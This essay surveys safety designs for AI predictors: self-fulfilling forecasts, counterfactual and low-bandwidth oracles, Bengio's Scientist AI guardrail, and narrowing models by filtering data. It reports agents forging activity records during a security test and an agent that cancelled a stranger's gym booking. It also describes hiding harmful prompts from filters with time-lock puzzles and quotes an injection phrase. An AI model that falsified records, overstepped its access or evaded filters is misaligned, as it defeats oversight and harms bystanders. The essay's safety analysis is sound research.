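An oracle that picks its forecast to minimise this loss will publish 0.98 and cause the run. The forecast is accurate, so the oracle will not have lied. If 100 banks were in this position, about 10 would have runs if the oracle published accurate forecasts of 0.10, compared with about 98 if it published accurate forecasts of 0.98.

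The oracle chooses the forecast with the lowest loss, regardless of whether it leads to ruin. If deposit insurance cut the probability of a run after a calm forecast from 0.10 to 0.01, the loss at the calm forecast would fall to 0.056, and the same oracle would choose calm. Log loss is lower when the outcome is more predictable, so the danger arises wherever the more predictable outcome is also the worse one.

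### Where such a preference could come from

Machine-learning researchers call this setting performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for predictions that influence what they predict. The influence can also make a forecast wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a program that predicts which route will be fastest, leading so many drivers to take it that it becomes congested.

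There is some direct evidence that people adjust to a machine's predictions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people faced the same choice in five rounds and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI's way of predicting never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants' behavior changed. The effect is modest, but nobody had tuned the predictions to produce it.

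An oracle that can influence events does not necessarily have an incentive to do so. A model that learns only from old records, for example, can't improve its score by changing them. Hudson describes several ways the incentive could still arise. A model might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or it might learn accuracy as a goal from historical data and later detect that it can influence the outcome it is forecasting.

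Ordinary competition could also select for self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a newspaper tries out two simple programs, one that always publishes 0.10 for banks like this and one that always publishes 0.98. After 100 banks each, the second has a much lower average loss, so the newspaper keeps it. Neither program has a goal or models its effect on depositors. This seems to me the most realistic route, because companies routinely compare models by their results.

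If the system is instead retrained on results, its final forecast depends on its starting one. If the newspaper starts with a forecast of 0.30, about a tenth of the banks suffer runs, so the next version forecasts 0.10 and stays there. If it starts with 0.70, nearly all of them suffer runs and the forecast settles at 0.98. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining converges to a stable forecast. Bank runs are still possible, but nothing in the retraining favors them.

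### Changing how the oracle is scored

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs. This guarantee assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this condition in 1956.

Without that assumption, the best-scoring forecast may not be accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) describes a bank where depositors react smoothly to the forecast probability of a run. Forecasts of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90 are all self-consistent, meaning that each produces a run with the probability it states. By the paper's formula, a forecast of 0.97 produces a run with a probability of about 0.94. It still scores better than an honest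 forecast of 0.90, with an expected log loss of 0.252 nats rather than 0.325, because it makes the run more certain.

For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues showed how to design scoring rules that make the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest, as long as the forecast's influence is bounded. But these rules are impractical because they make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. They also favour some self-consistent forecasts over others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this closeness to honesty. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a two-outcome model with audits.

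A cruder fix for the bank in the newspaper example is to give the oracle a bonus of 0.3 nats whenever the bank survives. Publishing 0.10 then has an expected net loss of 0.325 − 0.27 = 0.055, while publishing 0.98 has one of 0.098 − 0.006 = 0.092, so the oracle does better by publishing 0.10. But the bonus also directly rewards it for the bank's survival, and someone has to decide in advance which outcome deserves a bonus for every question, which is a task that oracles were partly meant to avoid.

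Hudson instead asks the oracle what would happen under each action the reader might take. Suppose a regulator asks about a bank whose chance of survival is 50% with an emergency loan and 25% without one. (Hudson takes these probabilities from an example by Othman and Sandholm.) An honest oracle leads the regulator to lend and has an expected loss of 0.693 nats. If the oracle falsely puts the chance with a loan at 20%, the regulator does not lend, so the false prediction is never tested and the expected loss falls to 0.562 nats.

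Hudson's remedy is to question two oracles and reward each with its own score minus the other's. For each action, the regulator relies on the more favourable forecast. If one oracle gives a dishonest forecast about the loan and the other gives an honest one, the regulator lends, and the dishonest oracle gets the lower score. Making the world more predictable no longer helps either oracle, because it would raise both scores equally.

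Hudson's main proof assumes that both oracles know the true probabilities, and the experiments used a toy environment. The method also depends on asking about each action separately. Suppose instead that two oracles published forecasts of a bank run and depositors followed the average. If one oracle forecast 0.10, the other could forecast 0.98. The average of 0.54 would start the run, and the first oracle would score badly.

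### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a more direct solution: never reward the oracle for an answer that anyone reads. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. People ask about something that a machine can measure later, such as whether a bank suffered a run.
2. The oracle gives its answer.
3. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs and the system hides the answer from everyone.
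4. After an erasure, an automated judge waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer.
5. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when its answer has no readers to influence, so its best policy is to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing what affects the reward. The reward does not depend on the state of the actual world, where people read the answer.

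In the newspaper example, suppose depositors who see no forecast behave as they do after a calm one, so the probability of a run is 0.10. In an erasure, the expected loss is 0.325 nats for an answer of 0.10 and 3.52 nats for an answer of 0.98, so the oracle answers 0.10. When the newspaper prints that answer, the probability of a run is still 0.10, so readers get an accurate forecast and the bank is probably safe.

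The design works less well if the bank is already in trouble. Suppose that, because of rumours, a run would have probability 0.60 without any forecast. The counterfactual oracle therefore answers 0.60. The newspaper prints this, depositors panic, and the probability rises to 0.98. The oracle had no incentive to cause a run but has made one much more likely. If a printed forecast of 0.10 would still have kept depositors calm, it would have been accurate.

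*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) makes this objection in general terms. Once someone has read the answer, the assumption that nobody reads it is false, so the answer "describes the wrong world". Armstrong and O'Rourke's own experiment shows the effect. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose profits rose when the public saw a favourable prediction. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. Under the formula that set these profits, a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

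How much this matters depends on who is asking and why. Someone who wants a warning usually wants to know what will happen if nobody intervenes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that forecasts of risk should ideally be self-negating, since people ask about a danger in order to prevent it. A bank supervisor who reads the 0.60 in private can arrange a loan before any depositor hears of the forecast. The counterfactual answer is the right one for the supervisor, and the mistake was publishing it.

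The limits on usefulness are more general. If one answer in 100 is erased, 1,000 questions produce only about ten scored answers to learn from, and the people who asked those ten questions get no answer. They must not ask a second oracle either, because the first might predict this and base its answer on what would happen once people read the second one's forecast. The automated judge must be safe from manipulation and needs an outcome to measure, so asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after the answer is erased. Answers about the distant future could not be scored until that time came.

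Heitzig would rather let people ask what will happen after they read the answer. Several forecasts may then be self-consistent, and choosing one of them is a way of steering the world, so the oracle reports a set of probabilities fixed by a mathematical rule. In one version, the set must include every self-consistent forecast. The newspaper would then print "between 0.10 and 0.98", assuming that reports are intervals and that the reaction to a range of forecasts always falls within the range of reactions to the individual forecasts in it.

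This answer is honest and involves no choice by the oracle, but it tells depositors almost nothing and could easily frighten them. Heitzig's narrowest version starts from what happens without a forecast and adds only what the answer could cause. For the bank without rumours it gives just 0.10, which is far more useful but omits the possible panic. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

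Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer, but the oracle must choose each answer from a short list that its designers wrote and believe is safe. People act on the answer, observe the result, give the oracle its reward and end the episode before asking another question. The oracle must pursue only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

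For example, the list might contain the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle would name the one whose shares it predicts will do best next week. It earns a reward of 1 if its choice does best, 0 if it does worst and something in between otherwise. A superintelligent oracle that can only name a company is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it.

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one can handle questions that need human judgement. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest using it to choose a research project to fund. The funder also supports a second project picked at random, compares the two and rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The comparison can be entirely subjective, but the funder has to pay for a random project every time.

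A short list of allowed answers does not prevent self-fulfilling ones, though. Suppose the newspaper's oracle may say only "run" or "no run", and it receives a reward of 1 for being right. If depositors react to "run" as they do to a forecast above 0.5, that answer is right with probability 0.98, while "no run" is right with probability 0.90. The oracle therefore answers "run", which can make the bank fail even though one bit is too little to persuade anyone to release the oracle from confinement.

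Armstrong and O'Rourke advised against such questions. A question is suitable if reading the answer does not change which answer is best. The question about the bank run fails this test, because "no run" is the best answer if nobody reads it and "run" is the best if everyone does. Applying the test requires some idea of how people will react, and the newspaper may not learn how nervous depositors are until it has printed the forecast.

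The list also limits how much anyone can learn from the oracle. If designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, it can choose among only 32 answers. Two oracles giving 5 bits each could together cover 1,024, but answers that are safe separately might be dangerous when combined. People can avoid this by checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second, which works only if half an answer can be checked on its own. More broadly, according to Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, it may be hard to see how to use a very restricted oracle for anything important enough to make the world safer.

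Both designs assume a powerful system that wants its reward and would escape if it could. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) think it is better to train a predictor that is highly unlikely to develop any preferences about outcomes.

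## Predictors trained to have no stake in outcomes

Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor called Scientist AI, which is meant to estimate how likely statements are to be true without preferring any outcome. They call such a predictor disinterested, in the sense that a judge should be.

Scientist AI's designers blame two ordinary training steps for the unintended goals of today's models. A model that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Developers then train it on human ratings, which rewards answers for their effect on the people rating them. Their design for Scientist AI leaves out both steps. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a comparison of alignment methods, describes the design as an architectural bet that growing capability can go into explaining and predicting rather than open-ended agency.

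### Funding and progress

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build non-agentic AI. It launched with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by the time the Gates Foundation gave it a grant that summer, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. LawZero (2025) said the grant would support work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. In July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero planned to use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026). Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million that September, by far the largest commitment (LawZero, 2026).

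The technology is much less advanced than the fundraising. The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues contains definitions, proofs and informal arguments, but no experiments, and it describes some components only by listing the requirements they must meet. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article by Be Giant.

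### From documents to probabilities

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a software patch for its pharmacy system is safe to install. The vendor writes on its website, "This patch is safe." An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like this. Scientist AI would learn from a rewritten version, such as "The vendor stated on 3 March that the patch is safe." The rewritten sentence is true even if the patch is unsafe, so the patch's safety remains an open question.

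Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting epistemic contextualisation. It labels every record in the training data as either a communication act or a factual observation. A communication act records that someone said something, along with the source, place and date. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Most material counts as a communication act by default. The scheme can also handle text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" is true if he said it.

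The predictor then learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement deserves after one starts from a prior belief and updates it on all the data. For the hospital, suppose that 95% of such patches are safe. Suppose also that vendors call a patch safe in 99% of cases where it is safe and 90% of cases where it isn't. The probability that this patch is safe, given the vendor's statement, is

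0.95 × 0.99 / (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 95.4%.

The vendor's assurance has barely changed the estimate, because vendors nearly always give one. A test in the hospital's own lab would be more informative. If safe patches pass it 98% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the patch is safe to 99.0%.

The target is P(y | x), the posterior probability of statement y given context x, and the predictor's estimate is Q(y | x). The training objective reaches its minimum of zero only if Q matches P on every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because the prior and the data determine its answers, rather than any plan to influence the reader. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

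Nobody can compute the exact posterior for questions like the hospital's, because that would mean weighing every possible explanation of the data. So a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes a few statements that might affect the answer. For a question about a pharmacy outage, it might propose "the patch restarts the database". Suppose the predictor gives that statement a probability of 30%, and estimates the probability of an outage as 20% with a restart and 0.1% without one. The answer is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 6.1%. The real system would average over several sets of such statements, and a person could read them as the reasoning behind the answer.

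A fixed rule also requires the Explainer to include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever a source claims X. Without this rule, the predictor could learn a lot about what vendors say but very little about patches.

### Withholding an answer

The predictor itself always returns a number. The scaffold around it decides whether to release the number, using the predictor as a guardrail. Designers specify a harmful event H in advance, and the scaffold asks how likely H is if it releases the answer and how likely H is if it doesn't. It compares the two on a log-odds scale, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)):

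Increase in risk = logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld)

If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system outputs "no prediction". Suppose the hospital's staff ask whether the patch closes a security hole, and the predictor's answer is 97%. Anyone who read this would install the patch, raising the chance of a pharmacy outage from 0.1% to 6.1%. In log-odds, the increase is −2.74 − (−6.91) = 4.17. With a threshold of 1, the system withholds the answer.

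The log-odds scale makes this rule stricter about rare harms than about likely ones. With the same threshold, the scaffold would block an answer that raised the chance of an outage from 0.1% to 0.3% (a log-odds increase of 1.10) but release one that raised it from 40% to 60% (0.81). Designers could fix this by also limiting the absolute increase in probability. The rule also treats silence as the safe choice, a harder problem that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. In the hospital example, silence leaves the security hole open.

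When several self-fulfilling forecasts are possible, each of which would come true if issued, the scaffold also selects among them by an explicit, audited rule, such as choosing the one with the lowest predicted harm.

### Consequence-invariant training

The central safety measure is a restriction on training. Training is consequence-invariant if it never favours one predictor over another because of what its answers would bring about once people use them. The restriction applies to the score that training tries to improve, to the way each step changes the predictor, and to the choice of which version to keep. It rules out several common forms of reinforcement learning:

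- Rewarding a system for results in the world, such as a closed sale or an installed patch.
- Training on ratings from users or evaluators, because an answer can then earn reward by pleasing the rater.
- Updating the predictor on the effects of its own deployed answers, even if the reward is only for accuracy.

The restriction also bars developers from testing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often, which is how the newspaper in the bank-run example ended up with a program that caused runs.

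Training can still use reinforcement learning where success means a better fit to fixed data. For example, Bengio and colleagues would let a component learn which databases to search if its reward came from reducing the predictor's error. The predictor may also learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If the hospital does have an outage, the record can go into the data for a later training run but must not influence the current one.

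Even if developers follow all of this, their customers may still select for predictors with good results, however those results came about. Hospitals, for example, might drop predictors whose forecasts turned out badly and renew contracts for the rest. Slow selection among a few products exerts the same kind of pressure as millions of training updates, but a much weaker one.

Bengio and colleagues also give a stricter mathematical definition, based on swapping future outcomes that the prior treats as equivalent while leaving the past unchanged. Consequence-invariant training must treat a predictor exactly as it would treat the same predictor with those outcomes swapped. Their example is a counter that moves up or down one step at a time and that forecasts can influence. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the counter to +5 from both above and below, because any pull toward +5 would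 come with an equal pull toward −5. It could still hold the counter at 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged.

The protection is therefore only as strong as the available symmetries. A bank run and a quiet month, for instance, are not equally likely, so they can't simply be swapped. Bengio and colleagues call this dependence a critical caveat but do not analyse it. For outcomes like these, the plain-language restriction on training probably provides more protection than the mathematical one.

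### The safety bound

Even with an honest objective, training could happen to produce a bad predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, when people use it behind the guardrail, it raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit compared with a system that never answers. They prove that, at every step of training,

Probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

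Before training, predictors have random parameters and can be grouped into narrow bands by their score on the training objective. R_shell is the highest proportion of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the proportion of dangerous predictors within a band.

Suppose at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band and training can raise this share a thousandfold. Then R_shell is 10⁻⁹, C_bad is 1,000, and the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could raise the share a billionfold, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

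The proof takes only a few lines. Before training, the dangerous share in each band is at most R_shell, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad. The average over the bands therefore can't exceed C_bad times R_shell. The hard part is showing that both numbers are small, and nobody appears to have measured either one. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. One obstacle is that random networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't generate good ones at random and count how many are dangerous.

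They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine Scientist AI as the guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that could gradually do severe harm to 100 users. Suppose this harm requires the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

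Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and it assumes that errors are independent, which the theorem does not. The assumption matters greatly because one flaw in a neural network can cause thousands of errors. Suppose one predictor in 10,000 fails to recognise slow manipulation. It would approve all 10,000 messages, so R_shell would be at least 10⁻⁴, and with a C_bad of 1,000 the bound would be no better than one in ten. The bound therefore depends on how many independent errors the harm requires, which could be as few as one.

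The argument for a small C_bad rests mainly on the fact that nothing in consequence-invariant training rewards harm. The rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks is little comfort by itself, because networks that play good chess are also vanishingly rare, yet training finds them easily when it rewards winning. Without a reward for harm, training could make dangerous predictors more common only if danger happened to go along with something it does favour, such as accuracy or coherence. This seems to me a good reason to expect a much smaller C_bad than for an agent that developers train on results, though it doesn't establish whether the factor is 10 or 10 million.

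Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the claim that R_shell is small by training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim, but a search that found none would not prove it.

A simpler result does not depend on the claim about C_bad. With enough training, the predictor approaches the true posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the fully trained predictor is too. But any predictor that people can actually build will still be some way from the posterior, and the result does not show that such a predictor is safe.

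### Goals hidden inside the network

A network might develop a goal that nobody rewarded, and researchers call such a network an inner optimiser. It could forecast accurately in general but give falsely reassuring answers when they served its goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that training penalises false answers because they make the predictor less accurate. But the penalty may be tiny. Suppose safety questions make up 1% of training, and the predictor gives false reassurance on one in 1,000 of them, adding 5 nats of loss each time. Its average loss rises by 0.01 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.00005 nats, which would be hard to notice among ordinary errors. The penalty could stop widespread deception, but for rare deception the argument depends on the bound.

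The second reply is that the Explainer reasons in plain sentences, and the predictor gives each one a probability. A false conclusion would therefore need support from false steps, which training also penalises and an auditor could spot. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it would have more difficulty carrying out a plan over many answers.

Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could encode beliefs that it never expresses in words. Extracting everything a model has learned is an open problem called eliciting latent knowledge, and they claim only a partial solution. They argue that this is enough, because a hidden optimiser would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, and the bound covers such patterns. Their argument therefore still depends on two unmeasured numbers.

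### When one wrong answer is enough

The argument from coordination fails for harms that take only one mistake. Suppose a laboratory asks whether an altered virus could spread between people, and the predictor wrongly puts the chance near zero. The table uses the same invented figures as before, with 1% of predictors making each error, independent errors and a C_bad of 1,000:

| Errors needed for the harm | Share of predictors that make them all | Bound after training |
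|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | None (the product exceeds 1) |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁹⁷ |

Bengio and colleagues accept this limit. They restrict the argument to harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction, and they recommend wide safety margins and a predictor that often abstains where errors would do serious harm. The restriction is reasonable for loss of control, since escaping human oversight would probably take many steps. But it makes the bound much less useful for biology or industrial safety, where one confident error could be enough to cause the harm.

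### Rewriting the data and matching ordinary models

The design depends on rewriting the training data, and Bengio and colleagues describe what the rewriting must achieve without giving a finished method. Much of the work could be fairly simple, because the default is to label text as a claim with a source and a date. Deciding what counts as a fact is harder. A laboratory's sensor readings might qualify as direct measurements, but if someone fabricated them, the predictor would learn from false data labelled as fact.

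Modern training sets are so large that software would have to make these decisions. The obvious candidate is an existing language model, but its mistakes would then become part of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues expect errors to be rare and suggest handling them with data-quality checks and more cautious predictions. They also rule out building the predictor itself on an existing language model, which would have been the least expensive option, though they think experiments with such a predictor could provide useful information about the approach.

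The predictor might also never learn to treat "the patch is safe" differently from "people say the patch is safe", because nearly everything people write is a claim and its training data would contain few confirmed facts outside science and mathematics. The Explainer's fixed rule addresses this by making the predictor estimate whether each claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect these estimates to be meaningful because one fact can explain many separate statements. If the patch does crash databases, for instance, that explains complaints from dozens of hospitals. But a widespread myth can also explain dozens of similar statements, so their expectation needs testing, as they acknowledge.

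It is also unknown whether Scientist AI could match the accuracy of ordinary models. Bengio and colleagues argue that it loses nothing in principle, since the rewriting adds information about sources and removes none. One could recover an ordinary language model from it by asking how likely each possible next word is. But this shows only that a sufficiently well-trained predictor would contain the same knowledge. Training one might take more data and computing than an ordinary model needs, and the formal accuracy results assume that both can grow without limit.

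### Harms outside the proof

The safety proof covers harm from the predictor's own misalignment. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude several other sources of harm:

- Misuse. An attacker could ask which hospitals are probably running unpatched software, and an honest predictor would estimate this accurately.
- Honest errors. The pharmacy system could fail because of a bug that left no trace in the data.
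- Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the system reads. The rewriting should help here, because "ignore your previous instructions" becomes a record of what a document said. Bengio and colleagues leave a full defence to future work.
- Agents that people build on top of the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact.

The proof also assumes that the harmful event H has already been defined. Bengio and colleagues note that a definition of harm that a powerful optimiser couldn't exploit would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their definition can be less demanding because nothing in training pushes the predictor to exploit gaps in it, but the guardrail still can't block a harm that nobody specified.

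Small risks can also add up. Suppose each released answer raises the odds of a disaster by 1%, which is well below any plausible threshold. If the increases compound, 1,000 answers multiply the odds by about 21,000 and turn a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. The proof sets a limit on total risk and assumes that the true posterior, with its guardrail in place, stays within it. Anyone deploying the system would have to check that assumption for their own use.

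### Replacing agents or guarding them

Scientist AI is a substitute for a general agent only if people use it instead of one. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a case that shows how the two differ. An Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the first person on the list. The man told it to undo this, but it couldn't.

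If a predictor had replaced the agent, he could have asked how likely a place was to open up and then decided whether to wait, and no part of the system could have cancelled a stranger's booking. If a predictor had served as a guardrail, the agent would have proposed the cancellation and the predictor would have estimated the harm before it went through. The predictor would probably have put the chance that another customer lost their place close to 100%, but this would have stopped the agent only if the designers had listed that harm. A guardrail doesn't replace the agent, which would still have access to the booking system if the guardrail failed.

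According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail that checks the actions of systems such as Claude and Gemini and blocks any that are too risky. Starting with a guardrail rather than a substitute may well be the better choice for a new organisation, since people who do not intend to give up their agents can still use one. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, switching half of all uses to a substitute reduced total harm from 10 to 6.55. A guardrail that prevented half the harm from every agent would reduce it to 5.

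A guardrail has to judge an agent that may be working against it. Lu and Bengio describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a security test, developed ways to make their activity records show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the agents investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. An honest predictor that received such a record could approve a harmful action. Labelling the record as the agent's claim would help, but the predictor would still need independent evidence of what the agent had done.

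Independent critics doubt that any external filter can offer a guarantee. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for some models no sufficiently fast filter can detect harmful prompts. The main construction uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can create quickly but that takes a long computation to open. An attacker puts a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle, but the faster filter doesn't. Blocking every suspicious prompt would mean blocking innocent ones too.

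They also proved that some harmful outputs can escape even a filter with more computing power than the model. These results concern specially constructed models, so they don't show that guardrails usually fail. They also don't contradict the C_bad and R_shell bound, which appeared a year later and doesn't cover adversarial prompts. But the results make it unwise to assume a guardrail will stop a capable adversary, however honest the guardrail's predictions are.

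Ball and colleagues also raise a simpler objection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why people who had such a capable and trustworthy system would keep using the untrusted agent. This is an argument for replacing the agent with the predictor, and it is strongest for work that ends in an answer, such as forecasting or proposing scientific hypotheses. Many customers also want the system to carry out the work. Bengio and colleagues would add audited software around the predictor to plan and act, but the whole system would then be an agent, and their proof does not cover its safety.

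## Narrow models: which hazards go and which remain

Narrowing a model restricts its knowledge but not its goals, whereas Scientist AI would have broad knowledge and no goals. How much hazard narrowing removes depends on whether knowledge outside the model's domain is absent or only hidden, and on how dangerous the domain itself is.

Suppose a payroll company wants a model that can only write Python programs. Its developers could train a model on Python alone, cut down a general model, filter the training data, or try to erase unwanted knowledge after training. These methods would differ greatly in how reliably they kept the model narrow.

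### Training on one domain

The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. AlphaFold was trained on protein data, so nobody can get it to write a phishing email. Giving it that ability would require building a second model.

However, some narrow skills are hard to learn from narrow data. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small neural networks on puzzles made of ones and zeros. In each of four easy puzzles, the network had to tell whether four particular digits contained an odd or even number of ones. In the hard puzzle, it had to do the same for all 16 of those digits together. Of 40 networks trained on the easy and hard puzzles together, 27 learned the hard one, but none of the 40 trained only on the hard puzzle had learned it after 2 billion examples.

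This is probably because a network that can solve the easy puzzles only has to combine four answers, which is much simpler than handling 16 digits at once. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is on real tasks. They point out that self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

The experiment also doesn't show that a narrow model needs broad knowledge in the everyday sense, since training on five related puzzles is still narrow. But the payroll company's model may need to learn much more than Python before it can write useful code. It has to understand requests in English, and it probably also needs to know what overtime, tax and parental leave are.

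### Cutting down a general model

According to Michaud and colleagues, most specialised models today are general models that developers have trained further on one task. To get a smaller model, developers can use distillation, which trains a small network to copy a large one's outputs on the chosen task. The alternative is pruning, which deletes parts of the large network and retrains the rest to recover lost performance.

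Michaud and colleagues compared these methods on Python, using a small open language model from Meta. They deleted between 30% and 80% of the neurons in the relevant layers and found that further training on Python recovered the lost performance. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning did better than distillation or training a new model from scratch.

However, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed to matter least for Python. Each skill therefore seems to be spread across much of the network, mixed in with the others. If the model had stored Python in some neurons and Roman history in others, choosing which neurons to delete should have worked much better than deleting them at random.

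The puzzle networks had the same problem. Even after the researchers pruned a network as much as they could while preserving its ability to solve one puzzle, they could often recover some ability on an unrelated puzzle. They solved this for the puzzle networks with extra training that penalised the use of many neurons. They did not test whether their pruned Python models had lost other skills, so although the experiment is good evidence that pruning makes a model smaller, it provides hardly any evidence that the model becomes narrower.

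### Filtering the training data

Developers can also train a broad model on data that leaves out a dangerous subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was a little over 8% of the main collection. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a small language model for a second check. This checking used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

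O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general tests, but much worse on questions about hazardous biology. They did no better than chance on those questions when they had to judge each answer separately.

The researchers next tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated text quickly undid those later safeguards but did not weaken the filter's effect.

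The resistance looks weaker when measured in dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these retraining runs would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good data to be the main obstacle, since the research dataset and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make.

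Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where that obstacle is small. Protein language models learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chat model learns patterns in text, and most of the relevant sequences are public. The team trained such models with viral proteins included and with them filtered out. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The filtering was therefore selective, though most of the loss came from a single family of viruses. But retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

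Filtering training data can be more precise if it removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was only about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, but did only slightly worse in biology and no worse in more distant subjects.

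It is unclear whether larger models are harder to restore. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more retraining, even as a share of their original training, but Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed proportionally less.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered hazardous questions well when given a passage containing the answer. A safeguard added after training helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied passage. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore be much less narrow than the same model without one.

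O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. If they are right, filtering is much better suited to preventing misuse than loss of control. A developer can remove most papers on dangerous viruses, but persuasion, planning and deceit appear throughout human writing, including in novels and business emails.

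With filtering, a developer who wants to offer several versions of a model has to train each one separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this by storing sensitive subjects in detachable modules. During training, text about virology, for instance, always updates the virology module and only sometimes updates the shared network. Deleting the module then removes most of the model's ability in virology. In a model with 800 million parameters and four such modules, this worked about as well as filtering and took one training run instead of five. It was also about as effective at preventing a small amount of retraining from restoring the removed abilities.

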